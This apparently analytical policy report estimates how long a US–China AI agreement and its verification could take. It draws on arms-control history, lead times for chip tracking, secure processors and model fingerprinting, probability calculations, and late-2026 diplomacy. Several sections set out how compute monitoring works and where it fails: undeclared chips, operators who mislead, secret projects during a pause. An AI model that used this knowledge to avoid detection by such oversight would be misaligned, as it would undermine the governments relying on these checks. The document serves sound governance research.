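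The database gives little support for the idea that intrusive verification causes delay once governments have signed. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START, INF and the JCPOA. Those last three also had the shortest delays from signature to first inspection among the seven regimes above. The ranking depends on weights the researchers chose, and even the biological convention, which has no inspectors, gets 18.82. Still, a demanding regime can evidently start quickly if its drafters have done the design work beforehand.

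Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for ratification in *Signed but Not Sealed*. The share of signatories that never ratified an agreement had no statistically significant relationship with its number of verification mechanisms, and the weak correlation was towards slightly better ratification of more heavily verified agreements. They suspect that domestic politics, such as the two-thirds majority a treaty needs in the US Senate, explains more.

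This does not contradict Coe and Vaynman. A government that finds the inspections intolerable will usually refuse to sign, so it never appears among the signatories that failed to ratify. Intrusiveness could therefore reduce participation mainly by deterring states from signing, with almost no visible effect on ratification. The study also recorded which states ratified rather than how long they took, so it provides little evidence about delay.

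The evidence on urgency, which Guest relied on for his main adjustment, is mixed. Bennett concludes that arms control treaties need a sense of urgency to get started, whether from a horrific use of a weapon or an imminent threat. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that Cold War false alarms about nuclear attack made governments much more open to arms control. Syria accepted inspectors within weeks, but it did so under threat of airstrikes from a stronger country. Fear of an accident that might harm everyone is a different motive, and none of the eleven agreements lets us isolate how much it speeds up verification.

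A shorter commitment may also be easier to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found that, in a random sample of agreements on different subjects, bargaining took twice as long when the agreement had no end date. Governments may choose short terms for easier subjects, so adding an end date to a difficult agreement would not necessarily halve the negotiating time.

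### The agreements that never happened

Guest's average includes only completed agreements. If difficult proposals tend to take longer and fail more often, the average will understate how long negotiation takes. Bennett's ten treaties have a similar problem, because they were chosen partly for their high ratification and compliance.

Leaving out failed efforts can greatly lower the median time from the start of talks to first inspections. With the two test treaties included, the median was 80 months. It rises to 200 months, or almost 17 years, after adding four efforts that produced no inspections: the 1964 freeze talks, the Cold War talks on conventional forces in Central Europe, the verification protocol for the biological convention, and the Trilateral Initiative on surplus weapons material. These failures were hand-picked, so 17 years is not a forecast.

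Guest partly avoided this bias by estimating the chance of serious negotiations separately from how long they would take. He put that chance at 40%, given widespread alarm about AI and a strong push for an agreement, and defined serious negotiations as ones that would eventually succeed if no catastrophe came first. His four-year estimate applied only to those negotiations, so quoting it without the 40% reintroduces the bias. Some bias remains in his estimate anyway, because talks that will succeed only after a very long time are still under way and missing from the average.

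He based the 40% on his own judgement, because he could find no good data on how often governments conclude the agreements they propose. For arms control, Kreps's dataset in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* may help. It covers agreements proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force for those that got that far. A researcher could use it to estimate the success rate and the delay together, although it probably omits informal proposals that diplomats dropped early.

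A forecaster interested in inspections also has to discard many of the agreements in the Uppsala database. Wan, Tefera and colleagues found in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that nearly 40% of the 128 agreements had no oversight. They counted 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They list SALT among the regimes with independent inspection, which is wrong for SALT I, but the concentration of verified agreements in the 1990s matches the dates above. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) likewise describes US–Soviet negotiations speeding up as the Cold War ended and slowing again in the 1990s. The typical verified agreement comes from a period when Moscow and Washington were becoming less hostile, and a US–China agreement might not have that advantage.

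Arms control may be too favourable a comparison. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that some nuclear agreements depended on each side accepting that the other was about equally strong. A government that expects the winner of an AI race to gain a lasting monopoly has less reason to settle for equality.

For an agreement that does get signed, the corrected groups give a rough starting figure of five to almost seven years from the opening of talks, or from the first proposal, to first inspections. Guest's data imply 3.3 years to signature. The median time from signature to first inspections is 20 months, or 43 months if the test treaties are included. The direct count from the start of talks to first inspections is about six and a half years, which is within that range.

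Fear of a catastrophe and a small number of parties would be reasons to estimate below the range. Needing untested technology would be a reason to estimate above it, because inspectors in most of the seven regimes checked missiles, tanks or nuclear material with methods they already understood. These dates also cover only the first inspections, and full operation in the same regimes typically came 27 months after signature.

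## How long the parts of AI verification would take to build

Past treaties are little help in estimating how long new verification technology takes to develop. Verifying an agreement on AI might require checking where the specialised chips are, what they are computing, whether each side tested the model it says it tested, and whether researchers are doing forbidden work. Inspectors could start counting chips almost as soon as a government let them in. Estimates of how long it would take to build a secure chip that records its own use, and to install it widely enough to matter, range from two to eight years.

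The most detailed estimates come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), by Scher and Thiergart. They reviewed earlier proposals, talked to experts, and estimated roughly how long each measure would take to design and put into use. They assumed that governments would be as committed as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so most of their lead times consist of engineering work. The table lists their estimates alongside the evidence for each measure.

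| Measure | Stated lead time | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips | Under 1 year, or at once given access | Similar counts of missiles; no trial between rival governments on AI chips |
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Under 1 year | Public data trace most chips to an owner |
| Joint monitoring of data centre gates | Under 2 years | Used at missile factories |
| Chips that report their location | 2–4 years | Current chips may not be secure enough |
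| Limits on network speed between groups of chips | Under 1 or under 2 years | Calculations only |
| Workload signatures | Under 2 years | Accurate where the operator cooperates |
| Re-running part of a declared workload | 1–5 years | Published methods, but no data centre that both sides trust |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | 1–3 years | Early designs |
| New secure chips, including replacement of the stock | 2–5 years | No working prototype of built-in metering in April 2026 |
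| Chips that can run models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production | Some current designs could probably still train models |
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | 1–4 years | Commercial versions, not secure against every state |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Under 1 year | Long used in other fields |
| AI systems that review secret code | 1–4 years | Commercial tools that look for bugs |

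These figures are less precise than they look. For network limits, Scher and Thiergart give under one year in their summary table and under two years in their detailed discussion. For chips that cannot train models, they give one to four years in one place and "at least 2 years, likely more" in another.

These lead times also have to be counted from the day serious work begins. A measure that needed less than two years in November 2024 is not ready now, because no government is known to have started the emergency programme that Scher and Thiergart assumed.

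### Finding and counting the chips

Each government would first declare its data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the list. Cameras and jointly watched gates would then show whether any chips had left, as resident monitors watched for missiles at Votkinsk. New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced types.

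Millions of AI chips already exist, and not all of their owners are known. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them (78%) to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners Epoch could not identify.

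Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. The sites that Epoch found through permits, company documents and satellite images held only 15% of the chips, but it searched only for large sites and used only public sources. Governments would do better, because they could require owners to declare their chips and use their own intelligence agencies.

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors and cameras could control known sites, with a complete shutdown as a last resort. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. Nuclear safeguards in Iraq were similarly weak at finding undeclared activity.

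Chips could also report their own location. Servers in known places would send each chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This method gives only a rough location, but it needs no site visits. Each chip must hold a secret digital key that proves its identity, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a capable government. If they don't, the scheme will have to wait for new hardware.

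### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips does not show what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart consider an agreement that bans very large training runs but lets existing models keep answering questions (inference). Training and inference both consist of simple arithmetic, so inspectors cannot tell them apart by looking at the building.

One approach is to account for the chips' time:

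unverified chip-hours = (number of chips × hours) − verified chip-hours

A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can verify 95% of them, 360,000 remain unverified. That is acceptable if a forbidden training run would take several million chip-hours, provided the inspectors add up the unverified chip-hours across all sites.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies report how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly every limit on AI research short of switching off the chips depends on this kind of accounting. Even a rule that never mentions chips, such as a delay before a company uses a new model internally, is hard to check if some of the company's computing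 is unmonitored.

One of several ways to verify the chip-hours is partial re-running, in which the operator keeps a detailed record of a training run and another party repeats small pieces of it to see whether the results match. The record contains some of the operator's most valuable secrets, so the other party has to repeat the pieces in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them. Much of the uncertainty in the estimate of one to five years comes from how long it would take to build such a data centre.

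Workload signatures need less equipment. An inspector watches the operator run an approved program and reads the code to confirm what the program is, while instruments record outside measurements such as power use and network traffic. In later checks, the inspector needs only new measurements to compare with the recorded pattern, and asks to see the code again if they differ from it or the operator changes the program substantially.

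Some experimental evidence supports this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software trained on records from real computing clusters identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The operators of those clusters had no reason to mislead anyone. Ansari found no systematic test against an operator who did, and no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone. The lead time of under two years is therefore plausible for a working instrument, but less plausible for one that a government would rely on to accuse a rival.

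#### Limiting the network between chips

Chips that train one model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips used to answer questions only need to send and receive text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of about 128 chips and restricting the connections between the groups. Their example uses Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters.

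During ordinary training, each group has to send an update for every parameter about every 6.2 seconds. At two bytes per update:

(405 billion × 2 bytes) / 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

The same group needs about 85 kilobytes per second to take in text, roughly 1.5 million times less than for training. Scher and Thiergart allow for training methods that reduce the traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which would still slow such training about a hundredfold while leaving enough bandwidth for text.

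This scheme is attractive because it uses existing types of equipment and inspectors never see any code. But loading the model through such a connection would take about 75 days, so the equipment would have to allow faster transfers on a monitored schedule. Services that produce images or video might not fit under the limit. Scher and Thiergart present their number as a demonstration, and engineers would have to revise it as training methods changed. A trial in a working data centre would show fairly quickly whether the calculation is right.

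#### Adding hardware or replacing it

A more ambitious measure puts a small secure processor beside each AI chip or server, inside an enclosure that shows or responds to tampering. The processor could record what the chip does and compare it with the operator's declaration, without showing inspectors the underlying code. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years for development and another year for production and installation. That adds up to two to three years, although the overall range they give starts at one year.

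Building the same functions into the AI chips could be more secure but takes longer. The extra circuits would need little space. One design that Ansari describes uses up to 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, for a total of at most 400 million. That is 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Making the circuits secure against the chip's owner is harder than fitting them on the chip.

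Ansari takes his schedule for built-in metering from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues, who estimated 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. The total is five and a half to eight years, while Scher and Thiergart estimate two to five years for new secure chips. The estimates probably differ partly because Scher and Thiergart assume an emergency effort in which governments would replace chips much faster than companies normally do.

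A chip that can run models but cannot usefully train them would simplify inspection, since inspectors would only need to confirm which chips were installed. Manufacturers already sell chips specialised for inference, but have had no reason to make those chips bad at training. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to make a version robust enough for a treaty.

### Confirming which model was tested

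If governments agree to test each new model for dangerous abilities before it is widely used, a verifier has to know that the developer later deploys the same model that was tested. The proposed method computes a digital fingerprint of the model and its code in a protected part of the chip, both during the test and during use. If the fingerprints match, the models are the same, and neither side has to reveal the model or the test questions.

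Some recent chips already have such a protected area, a feature called confidential computing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says it is usable for some forms of verification now but probably not secure against everything a state could do. Scher and Thiergart write that in 2024 Nvidia's version worked only with single chips and was not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. They estimate that a method fit for an agreement would take one to four years to develop, depending on whether existing chips can be made secure enough or governments need new ones.

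This lead time covers only the fingerprint. It does not include learning how to write a test that reliably reveals what a model can do, which Scher and Thiergart regard as a long-term scientific project. Two governments could be certain they had tested the right model and still disagree about whether the result meant the model was safe.

### Checking limits on research

Better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same chips, so an agreement that controlled only chips would weaken over time. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) therefore looks at how governments could check compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research. He lists 28 candidate measures and says some are not ready to use.

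The measures that could be used soonest depend on people. Auditors could work full time inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Governments could reward whistleblowers. Scher's model for this is a US securities regulator's programme that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. International inspectors could interview researchers, as they already have the right to do at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. These precedents show that governments can set up such arrangements, but not how often the arrangements would uncover forbidden AI research.

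Scher gives no lead times for the 28 measures. His earlier report with Thiergart estimated under a year for whistleblower programmes and interviews, and one to four years for AI systems that could examine secret material and report only a conclusion. Companies already use AI tools to review code for errors. To verify an agreement this way, both governments would also have to trust the system and confirm that it had seen all the relevant code.

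Monitoring chips helps less with research than with large training runs. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations required less computing power than eight H100s provide. Testing whether an idea works at full scale often takes larger experiments, which inspectors could detect more easily. For smaller experiments, inspectors would have to focus on the researchers, who Scher estimates number in the tens of thousands.

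That number may soon matter less. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A verification plan built around interviews could then be out of date before the inspectors finished training. Monitoring AI systems closely would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but AI systems are much easier to copy and harder to find.

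Scher also deliberately leaves open which research an agreement would ban. Auditors cannot learn to recognise banned research until negotiators have defined it, and defining it could easily take longer than hiring the auditors.

### Using access in place of technology

Governments could avoid much of the wait by letting inspectors see more. Scher and Thiergart make this point throughout their report, and it's the main reason they think verification would be feasible even if governments needed it very soon.

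| Task | With new technology | With more access | What inspectors might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the chips | Chips report their location, 2–4 years | Inspectors count them, under 1 year | Exact sites, layout and computing capacity |
| Check their use | Secure processors, 1–3 years | Inspectors read the code | Training methods and perhaps the model itself |
| Confirm which model was tested | Digital fingerprints, 1–4 years | Inspectors watch the tests | The model's abilities and weaknesses |

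The last column shows the drawbacks. In some of Scher and Thiergart's scenarios, the code and models in a leading data centre are as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. A government might therefore let a rival count its chips but refuse to let it read the code.

Some arrangements would reduce the risk of inspections exposing secrets. Inspectors could live at the site and have only limited contact with their own government for a time, since Scher and Thiergart suggest that what the inspectors learned might be obsolete within months or a couple of years. The operator could also show them a program running on harmless data instead of national security data. Governments could avoid putting AI data centres inside military bases or mixing AI chips with other sensitive computers. They are making those choices now, well before any negotiation.

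Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) also rely on access when they claim, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that their proposed halt would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan gathers chips into monitored facilities and switches off any whose use inspectors cannot verify. Confirming that a chip has no power is much easier than finding out what it is calculating. The paper's 2025 version accepts the possible leak of sensitive information as one of the drawbacks.

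The claim is believable for a halt that both governments badly want. It applies less to an agreement that lets most AI work continue, because inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden computing every day, and giving them more access would expose more secrets.

Governments have failed to settle this trade-off before, even when their proposals looked close. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how, in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. They did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Each government had based its figure on a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept, not on seismology. Better instruments might have narrowed the gap, but the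 governments would still have had to make that judgement.

### How far the estimates agree

Other studies support a lead time of several years for the main technical measures. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that, with serious effort, governments could verify rules on computing in data centres "within a few years". They rate such rules as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious work. Their scheme needs special verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre, checked by all parties, where computers can examine secret records without revealing them.

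Harack and colleagues reached this view by analysing proposed designs under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as rapid progress in algorithms and military use of the same AI systems. Their view is therefore more convincing than a best-case estimate, but it is still a judgement about hardware that engineers have yet to build and install.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, avoid giving a schedule. Drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews, they propose six layers of verification, each meant to provide evidence largely independent of the others:

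- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three layers could provide some assurance, though nobody knows how much, with relatively little preparation. The technical layers need substantial research first, and Baker and colleagues note that many of the devices have yet to be built or stress-tested. Their list of unsolved problems is more useful to a planner than another estimated range of years, because it shows which work has to succeed.

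Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 hardware measures on a scale from deployable to speculative. He based the ratings on published research and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. Cloud companies' billing records and basic power monitoring are already usable. The measures most useful for a treaty, including built-in metering and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, are among the least developed.

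*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) gives a shorter estimate of one to two years to develop the verification technology. It is another publisher's summary of Plan A, a scenario released in July 2026 in which the United States and China cooperate to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out the scenario and has a separate verification plan. Because the estimate is secondhand, it deserves less weight than one whose authors explain their method. If it covers development alone, it matches Scher and Thiergart's figure for a secure processor, not counting the year of production and installation. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the scenario to a fairy tale in which world leaders set politics aside, and a schedule this short would probably need that degree of cooperation.

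Experts disagree more than these ranges suggest. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for hardware-based verification between states run from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for production at scale, to "total impossibility".

The studies that do agree are not independent of one another. Scher co-wrote the Oxford report led by Harack, as did Aarne, whose figures Ansari uses. Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the six-layer proposal. Baker, Brundage, Harack and Scher all took part in the expert discussion behind the UN brief. This overlap is to be expected, since these are the people who know the subject best, but several reports that say "a few years" are weaker evidence than several separate measurements would be.

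Work in 2026 has mainly clarified what is missing. Ansari separated the measures that already exist from those that are only designs, Scher extended the search to research restrictions, and Koopmanschap and Barten showed how much depends on finding undeclared chips. None of this justifies shortening the lead times Scher and Thiergart gave in November 2024. Seventeen months after their report, Ansari still rated built-in metering as having no working prototype.

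### What money cannot speed up

More money would speed up much of the work. Governments could fund several designs at once, buy sensors in bulk, and hire enough inspectors to count chips at many sites. Producing chips, establishing trust in the hardware, and running joint tests are harder to speed up.

A new chip has to be designed, manufactured and tested before anyone can install it, and only a few companies can make the most advanced types. Even after production starts, new chips take more than a year to become a large share of the world's computing power. A government could speed this up by switching off old chips, but it would lose the work they were doing.

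Adding a processor to existing chips avoids the wait for new chips, but to cover Epoch's 20.2 million chips in a year, technicians would have to fit about 55,000 a day. If each server holds eight chips and needs one enclosure, they would still have to install about 6,900 enclosures a day. An agreement that started with the largest data centres could reach useful coverage sooner, so verification might begin well before the system was fully operational.

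Both governments also have to believe that the verification hardware contains no hidden means of spying or sabotage. China would have good reason to worry about a processor designed in the United States, and the United States about one made in China. The designers of the information barrier for nuclear warheads faced the same problem with only a few instruments at a few sites. For AI verification hardware, each country would have to satisfy itself about the design, the factory and the finished product.

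Scher and Thiergart favour adding a simple processor partly because it is easier to examine than an AI chip. Engineers have published open designs for security chips that anyone can inspect, though these chips are far less powerful than AI chips. According to Baker and colleagues, checking that a scan of a finished chip matches its published design is an unsolved problem. Extra funding can pay for more examiners, but each government has to do its own examination. If either finds a fault, the designers have to correct it and submit the hardware again.

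Joint tests also have to happen in sequence, as the three trials for the nuclear test ban did. For AI chips, a joint trial can't start until the two governments agree on what the device may reveal and where to test it. Cooperation between researchers is at an earlier stage. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, examines the possibilities and limits of cooperating on verification.

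Scher and Thiergart's lead times probably leave out part of this delay, because they mostly cover technical development and assume strong political support. CargoScan, the X-ray machine used under the INF Treaty, took 27 months from signature to set up at a single factory. A secure processor for AI chips would use newer technology, protect more valuable secrets and be needed at far more sites. One year, the low end of their range, therefore seems too short for anything beyond a prototype. Two to three years from the start of a serious joint programme is more plausible for the first large data centres, and the rest would take longer.

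## Calculating whether negotiations leave enough time

Guest assumed that negotiators would have time to work out verification before they signed. A simple subtraction can test this. A verification measure is ready in time if:

design time < date governments need it − date work on it starts

The right-hand side is the design window. For equipment, the left-hand side has to include production and installation, so it should use the lead times for AI verification. If engineers start when the talks open and governments want the checks working at signature, the window equals the negotiating period. Starting a year earlier adds a year to the window, while waiting until the text is nearly finished leaves almost no time. Nobody knows these durations exactly, so the most useful answer is a probability.

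### A worked example

Guest's 90% range for the time from widespread alarm about AI to a signed agreement was two to eight years, and he pictured the distribution as roughly lognormal. A duration is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Such a duration can't be negative, and its long tail of late finishes suits projects that overrun more often than they finish early.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding a secure processor to existing chips would take one to three years and that new secure chips would take two to five, but it gives no probabilities for these ranges. The example assumes that they are also 90% ranges of lognormal distributions, and that the time to design a measure is independent of the time to reach an agreement. These assumptions are convenient but hard to defend in detail, so the results are illustrative and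 not a forecast.

Two formulas turn a range into a distribution:

median = √(low × high)

spread = ln(high / low) / 3.29

The 3.29 comes from the bell curve, 90% of which lies within 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the middle.

| Duration | Range, years | Median, years | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm to signature | 2–8 | 4.00 | 0.421 |
| Secure processor | 1–3 | 1.73 | 0.334 |
| New secure chips | 2–5 | 3.16 | 0.279 |

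The next step compares the medians and divides by the combined spread. For the secure processor:

ln(4.00 / 1.73) / √(0.421² + 0.334²) = 0.837 / 0.538 = 1.56

About 94% of a bell curve lies below 1.56 standard deviations, so the processor has a 94% chance of being ready by signature. For new chips, the same calculation gives 0.47 standard deviations, which means a 68% chance.

These figures assume work starts at the moment of alarm. The next table adds two less favourable cases and two other measures from the same source. In the last column, the median time from alarm to signature is one year, with the same relative spread as Guest's estimate (a range of six months to two years).

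| Measure | Lead time, years | Work starts at the alarm | Work starts halfway to signature | Signature after about one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure processor | 1–3 | 94% | 61% | 15% |
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | 1–4 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Re-running part of a declared workload | 1–5 | 82% | 43% | 11% |
| New secure chips | 2–5 | 68% | 18% | 1% |

Guest's assumption is fairly plausible with a full four-year window, but much less so if governments spend half that time arguing over the text before they fund any engineering. A regime that needs several of these measures also won't be ready until the slowest one is.

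The results depend heavily on the lead times. If a secure processor takes two to three years, which is the more plausible range, the three probabilities fall to 87%, 32% and 2%. If new chips take five and a half to eight years, the slower schedule that Ansari repeats, the most favourable figure falls from 68% to 12%.

### If the two durations move together

The length of the negotiations and the time needed to design verification are probably correlated. Hostile relations or a very broad agreement would slow both the talks and the joint tests of equipment, which would make the correlation positive. It could also be negative, because delegations in a hurry might leave the difficult definitions to the engineers, which would shorten the talks and lengthen the design work.

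A correlation of r between the logarithms of the two durations changes the combined spread to:

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

| Case | r = −0.5 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure processor, four-year median | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| New chips, four-year median | 65% | 68% | 74% |
| Secure processor, one-year median | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| New chips, one-year median | 3% | 1% | Under 1% |

A positive correlation between the length of talks and design time makes the result favoured by the medians more likely. If talks usually outlast the design work, the correlation raises the chance that the design will be finished before they end. It lowers that chance if talks are usually too short, because it removes most of the cases in which long talks coincide with quick design work. These changes are all smaller than the effect of shortening the talks.

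### Fear shortens the design window too

Guest expected the fear to speed up the talks, but faster talks would also leave less time to design the verification equipment, making it less likely to be ready when the talks end. This is a serious problem for his assumption.

If urgency made talks four times as fast, the probabilities would stay the same only if engineering sped up by the same factor. The median lead time would have to fall from 21 months to about five for the secure processor, and from 38 months to under ten for new chips, including replacement of the existing stock. Neither seems likely. Scher and Thiergart also assumed a very high level of government commitment in their estimates, so shortening these lead times further for urgency would count the same motivation twice.

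A delay between signature and the start of verification would give the equipment a better chance of being ready. If governments signed after about a year but could wait another six months for the equipment, the chance that the processor would be ready would rise from 15% to about 38%. For new chips, the chance would rise from 1% to about 4%.

Guest did see one reason why frightened governments might negotiate slowly. They could delay agreeing on a final text while they learned which safety measures worked best. That would leave more time to develop verification, provided someone was working on it.

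### What urgency brings besides haste

Urgency also brings money, access and political consent. A defender of Guest's assumption could fairly object that calculations using fixed lead times leave out most of these effects.

Historically, the time needed to set up verification has depended most on how soon governments consent to work together. The threshold test ban went thirteen years without a joint experiment, but the joint work then took only two and a half years. Frightened governments might avoid the thirteen-year delay, but two and a half years is still far longer than a one-year negotiation.

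Giving inspectors access to count chips can replace some of the verification technology. If organising the first counts takes three to twelve months, they would have an 88% chance of being ready by the end of a negotiation with a median length of one year. The three-to-twelve-month range is an assumption, but it includes the seven months between the INF Treaty's signature and its first inspections.

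Money helps less with the hardest measures, because their trials have to run one after another. The reply therefore works for an agreement that inspectors can check mainly by counting chips and confirming that they are switched off, but not for one that permits most AI work and bans a small part of it, unless governments are frightened enough to show each other their code. Guest's proposal was closer to the second kind, since it prohibited only risky training runs.

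### The US–China talks in late 2026

The United States and China have a dialogue on AI, which is some way short of a negotiation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that officials met in Geneva for an earlier dialogue in May 2024, and that later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society says this was mainly because it was staffed by generalists from institutions that had neither technical capacity nor authority over advanced models.

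The two governments agreed to a new dialogue after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. By September their teams were discussing AI within the trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The September summit in Washington added the incident channel described earlier. The two sides still had to settle its details when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

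Before that trip, Bessent named four aims for the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. They were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. The aims did not include verification.

The main result on AI that Bessent reported from Shenzhen was an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) An unwritten promise about who makes decisions inside a command post would be extremely hard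 to verify.

It is unclear how much regulation Trump would accept. He told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good". But he also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Xi asked for more communication and coordination to prevent risks. Neither position resembles the widespread alarm from which Guest counts four years, although Veja reports that OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian government portal and several US government sites.

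The two governments are also still competing over the chips that inspectors would have to count. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. If China succeeds, engineers will probably have to adapt any secure processor to two families of hardware, and each government will have to examine both versions.

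Outside experts expect modest results. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, judges that binding agreements with real force are probably not possible now. He recommends that each country improve safety for its own reasons and exchange some methods for testing models. Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years to produce technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single arms control treaty.

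Asia Society also finds that neither government has an institution with both the expertise to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results. American expertise is mainly in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models under voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot control the models' release. In April 2026 the White House removed the Center's new head after four days. China has no body with clear authority to do the same work. Verification would also require expertise in inspecting data centres, which officials who can test models don't necessarily have.

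Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could create a technical group on verification there, but the dialogue's stated aims don't require one.

The time before formal negotiations begin could be useful if engineers work during it. If they start two years before the alarm and governments sign a median of one year after it, the chance that the secure processor is ready rises from 15% to about 94%, and the chance that new chips are ready rises from 1% to about 45%. The head start offsets almost all of the effect of hurried talks for the secure processor and a large part of it for new chips.

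### How soon governments might need verification

The danger might come before a treaty is signed, although signature is a convenient deadline to use. Guest wrote that a full forecast would also need the time between widespread alarm and a point of no return, after which an agreement would come too late, but he had not estimated that interval.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario leaves plenty of time because the United States and China reach an agreement long before they need the most demanding checks. As Gan describes it, they agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, but pause frontier development only in 2035. Given the lead time of two to five years, engineers who started on new secure chips in 2029 would have about a 99% chance of finishing by the pause.

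Governments that waited for a dramatic advance in AI would have much less time. The AI Futures Project has also forecast how long AI would take to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Gan reports that the shortest median forecast is 9 months and the longest is 18, while the 90th percentiles lie between 3.6 and 15.5 years. Even forecasters who expect rapid progress therefore see a substantial chance that this stage will last for years.

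We can use these figures in the readiness test if we treat them as lognormal distributions and pair the lower median with the lower 90th percentile, and the higher median with the higher 90th percentile. Suppose engineers start work when AI automates machine-learning engineering, and governments need the result before AI surpasses human scientists.

| Measure | Faster forecast of AI progress | Slower forecast of AI progress |
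|---|---|---|
| Secure processor | 25% | 47% |
| New secure chips | 13% | 34% |

The pairing is a guess. All the forecasts come from one group, so opinion in the wider field probably varies more. Even on the slower forecast, each measure has at most an even chance of being ready. Waiting for unmistakable evidence of danger would be a poor plan for any verification that needs new hardware.

### Why a pause gets harder to hold

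Governments might try to avoid this problem by pausing AI development first and finishing the verification system during the pause. Gan's model of a pause, mentioned earlier, shows how that time may also run out.

The model has a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing ideas from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to absorb, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

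If both countries pause while their computing power doubles every six months, a secret project launched later in the pause takes less time to catch up. Comparing the countries' best models would not reveal this, because neither country's models would have changed.

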